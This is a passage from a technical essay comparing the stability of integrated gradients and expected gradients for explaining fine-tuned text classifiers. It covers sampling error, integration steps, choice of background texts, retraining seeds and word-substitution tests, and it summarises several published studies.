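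It is even more doubtful that this would extend to text. Klein and colleagues left language out because it needs its own explanation methods and measures. They found that the rankings of methods depend heavily on the kind of input. LIME, for example, had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds but did poorly on images.

One advantage that expected gradients has on images largely disappears on text. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, which expected gradients avoids by averaging over real images as baselines. An ordinary review contains no mask tokens, so integrated gradients with a mask baseline doesn't automatically give any word a score of zero. Expected gradients uses real reviews as baselines, and a common word such as "the" sometimes scores zero for a given draw because the baseline review has the same word in the same position.

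Real baselines are also harder to use with text than with photographs that are all the same size. Using one review as a baseline for another means cutting it to fit and blending the two reviews' embeddings. If expected gradients works well on images because its baselines are realistic, these steps could remove much of the benefit.

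## Which method is more stable, and at what cost?

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline returns the same scores on every run, while the scores from expected gradients vary. Expected gradients also usually needs more computation to reach the same precision. Stability also depends on how much the scores change when a developer picks another baseline or background sample, retrains the classifier, or rewords the text. Most of these effects remain untested for expected gradients on fine-tuned language classifiers.

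| What changes | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeated run) | Same scores if the points on the line are fixed | Scores vary, with an error that shrinks as the draws increase |
| Baseline or background sample | Scores can change a lot between blank tokens | Tested on images and tables, but not on the tokens of a text |
| Classifier, after retraining | Top words often differ | Untested on text |
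| Wording of the text | Small substitutions can change the scores | Untested on text |

### Repeated runs

Expected gradients estimates a word's average score from randomly drawn background texts. If the word "dull" scores 3 against half of the background texts and 0 against the other half, its true score is 1.5, and each draw is 1.5 too high or too low. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the true score, is therefore 1.5/√k after k draws.

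| Draws | Standard error | Share of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Captum's default) | 0.67 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 200 (SHAP's default) | 0.11 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1% |

Making an estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many draws. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) cite the same ratio for random sampling in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, with 100 points for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

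Words whose scores largely cancel need far more draws. If "dull" scored 3 against half of the texts and −2.9 against the rest, its true score would be 0.05, and 100 draws would leave a standard error of about 0.3. A heat map could then show "dull" as evidence for the label in one run and against it in the next.

Sampling error can also change the ranking. Suppose "lifeless" scores 1.3 against every background text, so "dull" should rank above it with 1.5. With five draws, "dull" scores below 1.3 whenever two or fewer of the draws score 3, which happens half of the time. With 200 draws, the ranking is wrong about 3% of the time.

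Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but every repeat has the same error. A developer could also try several seeds and keep the most convenient heat-map, a risk that Baniecki and colleagues mention for research in general.

### How many steps does integrated gradients need?

Integrated gradients has a numerical error of its own, which repeated runs cannot reveal. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured it on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using 100 texts from each of three datasets. They compared the sum of the scores with the sum that completeness requires:

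error = |Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|.

For a large BERT model that sorts news articles by topic, more than 60 of the 100 texts reached an error of 5% within 100 steps, and 98 did so within 1,000. A few texts still had very large errors, some above 700% with 5,000 steps. The error did not fall steadily, and Makino and colleagues recorded the first step count at which it fell to 5%, so some of the 98 texts may have met the target only briefly.

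They trace the problem to slopes that are near zero along most of the line and change sharply in a few places. Ten steps at multiples of 0.1 would miss a spike at α = 0.15. For one text, 870 steps caught a large slope that 270 steps had missed. These spikes fall in different places for different texts, so no single number of steps suits them all. Yet earlier studies of text classifiers fixed the number in advance, at between 10 and 1,000.

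The resulting errors were concentrated on certain tokens. A word can therefore appear dark in a heat-map because of numerical error. Average results can hide such cases. For example, extra steps hardly changed average comprehensiveness in Enguehard's experiments, as one would expect if most texts converge early and a minority do not.

Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps for each text, for example by doubling it, until the error settles. The error can be small by chance, so it is safer to continue until two successive results pass the check and the token scores have stopped changing. Makino and colleagues also found that equally spaced points consistently gave better results than Gauss–Legendre integration, the more refined rule that Captum uses by default.

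### Comparing the methods at equal cost

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the number of gradients is a reasonable measure of computation. For the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), the exact integrated gradients score of x₁ is 1, and a sum over gradients at m equally spaced points gives 1 + 1/m.

With (0, 2) and (2, 0) as the background set, x₁ scores 3 against the first baseline and 0 against the second, just as "dull" did. A draw that uses the first baseline gives 4 − 2α, which averages 3 but ranges from 2 to 4 depending on the random position α on the line. This extra variation raises the standard error from 1.50/√k to about 1.55/√k.

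| Gradients | Error of integrated gradients | Standard error of expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 46% |
| 50 | 2% | 15% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The slope of this function changes smoothly, which suits integrated gradients. The method's error could be much larger on a text where the slope spikes over a narrow stretch of the line. Choosing points at random would not fix this, because random points miss a narrow stretch more often than evenly spaced points do.

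*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a result for image classifiers that agrees with the calculation: expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients when both use the same number of samples. The article used 500 samples for every method in its tests and leaves open how to compare methods fairly when some need more samples than others.

A developer can reduce the cost of expected gradients by spending each gradient on a new baseline. With m randomly drawn baselines and n random points on each line, the variance of the estimate is

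σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn),

where σ_b² is the variance of the scores between baselines and σ_w² is the average variance along a line. For x₁ in the example, these are 2.25 and about 0.17. A budget of 5,000 gradients gives a standard error of 0.022 with 5,000 baselines and one point each, but 0.15 with 100 baselines and 50 points each. The second plan is nearly seven times less precise for the same cost.

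Baniecki and colleagues nevertheless averaged 50-step integrated gradients over the baselines. This suited their study of the error from the choice of baselines, because it largely removed the error from random points. With 50 steps for each of 128 background examples, the method requires 6,400 gradients per prediction.

### Choosing the background texts

Drawing more often from a small background set does not make the set more representative. In the "dull" example, 10,000 draws from a random sample of 100 reviews would give a very precise estimate of the average over those 100 reviews. But that average would still have a standard error of 0.15, or 10%, as an estimate of the average over all the training reviews.

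If integrated gradients used one randomly chosen review as its baseline, "dull" would score either 3 or 0. Expected gradients is more stable than that because it averages over many reviews. A fixed blank token removes all random variation, but the result then depends on which token the developer chose.

Baniecki and colleagues propose to improve the background set with a procedure they call "compress then explain". It replaces random sampling with an algorithm called kernel thinning, which searches for a small subset of examples that closely resembles the full dataset. They measure resemblance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions over the two sets and takes the largest gap. The developer then runs the explanation method as usual, with the selected examples as the background.

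They tested the procedure on small, fully connected networks, repeating each experiment 33 times, and measured error against an explanation computed with a much larger background set. Compared with random samples of the same size, the selected examples reduced the estimation error of expected gradients by 35% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 40% on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 21% on small photographs (CIFAR-10). By the square-root rule, random sampling would need about 2.4, 2.8 and 1.6 times as many examples to match these results, which roughly agrees with the two- to threefold saving the paper reports. Choosing cluster centres, another common way to summarise a dataset, did not consistently help.

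The paper's theory only partly supports using the procedure with expected gradients. It bounds the error in the model's average output when background examples replace missing features. If every feature is missing, this is the average output over the baselines, which determines the total of the expected gradients scores. The proof does not bound the error in how that total is divided among the features, so the evidence for better individual scores comes from the experiments.

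None of those experiments applied expected gradients to the tokens of a text. For the IMDb film reviews, Baniecki and colleagues took DistilBERT's last-layer vector for each review, just before the classifier, and selected a small set of these vectors. Selecting 128 from 25,000 took about 5 to 10 seconds, and the set represented the full collection better than a random sample did. The selection step is therefore fast enough for a large text collection, but these results do not show that token scores become more accurate, because a last-layer vector summarises a whole review, while expected gradients compares individual words at matching positions.

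A developer could still use the method to choose reviews as baselines, then compare the token scores with those from a very large random sample. Cutting the reviews to the length of the input may undo some of the benefit, since a representative set of reviews may not yield a representative set of fragments. Selecting from passages that already have the right length would be better, although the developer would have to repeat the selection for different input lengths.

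### Retraining the classifier

Zafar and colleagues found that two classifiers often have different top words even if they differ only in the random starting values of their added layers. They tested four pretrained models on four datasets, kept only the texts for which both classifiers in a pair predicted the same label, and compared the top-scored quarter of the tokens. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either list. If each list has five tokens and they share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Two randomly chosen quarters of a long text's tokens would overlap by about 14% on average.

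The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing tokens, so it is not a form of expected gradients.

| Pretrained model | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53% | 69% | 65% |
| RoBERTa | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| DistilBERT | 74% | 77% | 70% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 59% | 69% | 63% |
| Average | 56% | 68% | 65% |

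Integrated gradients was the least stable of these methods on average, but its overlap varied so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one classifier. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since Zafar and colleagues used 50 integration steps for every text. Their classifiers shared more parameters than usual because training changed at most the last two layers of the pretrained model. Fine-tuning every layer could produce larger differences.

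Low overlap is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to classifiers that give the same outputs for every possible input. These classifiers agreed only on the labels of the texts in the comparison. Integrated gradients also depends on their outputs at the artificial points between the baseline and the text, where nothing in training made them agree.

Zafar and colleagues also replaced the added layers of a trained classifier with random ones and explained its output without further training. The top tokens from integrated gradients overlapped with those of the trained classifier by 50% on average, compared with 56% between two trained classifiers. For KernelSHAP, the overlap was 29%, compared with 65%. Much of the integrated gradients ranking therefore seems to come from what the trained and untrained classifiers shared, namely the text and most of the pretrained model.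 Using the unsigned L2 norm may also have contributed to the overlap.

However, some overlap between the explanations for a trained network and an untrained one can be legitimate. The *Distill* article constructs an image dataset in which scattered noise reveals the correct class. On this dataset, expected gradients gives similar maps for an accurate network and a random one, even though the accurate network does use the noise.

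No published study appears to have repeated these tests with expected gradients on text. Averaging over many lines might smooth out unusual gradients along any one of them, but it should not remove real differences in what two classifiers rely on.

Those differences depend on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models for each dataset and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network. In one artificial task, every text in the first class contained the name "John" and every text in the second contained "James". The explanations were almost identical across models. When the researchers replaced "James" with random words, only the absence of "John" distinguished the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one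 model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7.

Harmless comments in toxicity detection are similar, since they are harmless largely because they contain no insults. No single word obviously explains the label, so integrated and expected gradients may also be less stable on this class. Loncour and colleagues found still larger differences between tasks. Explanations were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion. They suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

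One response is to train several classifiers and report how their explanations vary. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, recommend this after finding that explanations varied between equally accurate French news classifiers. They also tried a simpler model based on linguistic features, which gave identical explanations after every training run but was slightly less accurate. Explaining five classifiers with integrated or expected gradients takes five times as many gradient computations as explaining one, and all five must also be trained.

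Another response is to score sentences instead of tokens. *More Than Words* repeated the attributions ten times on IMDb reviews and found that the median overlap was 5 to 22 percentage points higher for sentence rankings than for token rankings, depending on the model. Part of this gain comes automatically from having fewer sentences than tokens to choose from. In a four-sentence review, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random choices would match a quarter of the time. Scoring sentences also loses the word-level detail.

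### Five seeds on legal texts

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, measured a different effect of retraining. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, with five random seeds to predict which human rights an applicant claims a state has violated. Each time, they tested the sufficiency of integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. They also trained a version with a penalty intended to reduce bias.

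The table shows the mean sufficiency and its standard deviation across the seeds. Lower is better.

| Classifier and tokens kept | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1% | 0.128 ± 0.010 | 0.129 ± 0.011 |
| Standard, 10% | 0.124 ± 0.010 | 0.128 ± 0.011 |
| With penalty, 1% | 0.168 ± 0.022 | 0.160 ± 0.017 |
| With penalty, 10% | 0.257 ± 0.081 | 0.180 ± 0.018 |

On the standard classifier, the two methods' sufficiency scores were about equally stable between seeds. With the penalty, the scores for integrated gradients varied much more when the test kept 10% of the tokens. But two classifiers could reach the same score with entirely different top words, so similar scores do not mean similar explanations. The standard classifier's scores also hardly changed when the test kept ten times as many tokens, so they may depend more on how the classifier responds to a text full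 of masks than on which tokens remain.

In the study, the penalty raised the F1 score by about 0.014 with the first seed, but the average change over all five seeds was −0.014. A narrow advantage for integrated or expected gradients on one trained classifier could also disappear with more seeds, though the study did not include expected gradients.

### Changing a few words

A small edit to a text can change the attribution scores without changing the predicted class. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) search for such edits with an algorithm called TEA. It first sets each word's embedding to zero in turn and records how much the scores for the whole text change. Starting with the word that has the largest effect, it uses a masked language model to propose 15 replacements that fit the context. It keeps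 a replacement if the predicted class stays the same and the scores move further from the original scores.

They measure instability as the largest ratio

k = (change in scores) / (change in text)

that the search can find. The change in scores is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the old and new scores. It is 0 when the scores are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are reversed. The change in text can be, for example, a distance in meaning computed by another language model.

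In one example from Ivankay and colleagues, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The classifier labels both sentences negative, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, but the correlation between their word scores is −0.05. Ivankay and colleagues ran the search on fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers, as well as older networks. The explanation methods they tested included integrated gradients. In nearly all cases, TEA's estimates of instability were 30% to 150% higher than those of an earlier attack, which had therefore understated the problem.

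The search looks for the worst case, so its results do not show how often an ordinary edit would have this effect. A change in the scores is also not always a fault. In another example, the classifier labels an article as sports, and the algorithm replaces "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers" (an American football team). The correlation between the scores falls to 0.02. But the new words are strong evidence for "sports", so a faithful explanation should give them credit and might give less to the other words.

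More recent tests of how explanations respond to changes in wording still do not cover expected gradients. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) replaces words with synonyms at a probability of 20% and explains fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers. It uses SHAP's KernelExplainer, which, unlike expected gradients, does not average gradients over background sentences.

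Expected gradients with real sentences as baselines is also sensitive to shifts in token position. If a synonym splits into two tokens where the original word had one, every later word moves one position to the right and is compared with different background words, which can change its score. A baseline made of one repeated token avoids this problem. In tests of expected gradients on edited texts, reusing the same random draws for both versions where possible helps keep sampling error from being mistaken for an effect of the edit.

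### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

A stable method can make the same mistake every time. The *Distill* article describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, integrated gradients gives this feature a score of zero, even though the value would be fatal. Repeating the calculation or adding steps would not change the result. Expected gradients also converges on a stable answer with enough draws, but the answer will be irrelevant if the background set does not suit the user's question.

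Stability across classifiers can be just as misleading. The same article describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits with a small patch in one corner whose brightness reveals the correct class. An edge detector's outline of the digit looks like a sensible explanation, but it would be the same for any network because the detector never uses the network. Removing the patch shows that the network relies heavily on it, as the expected gradients map indicates.
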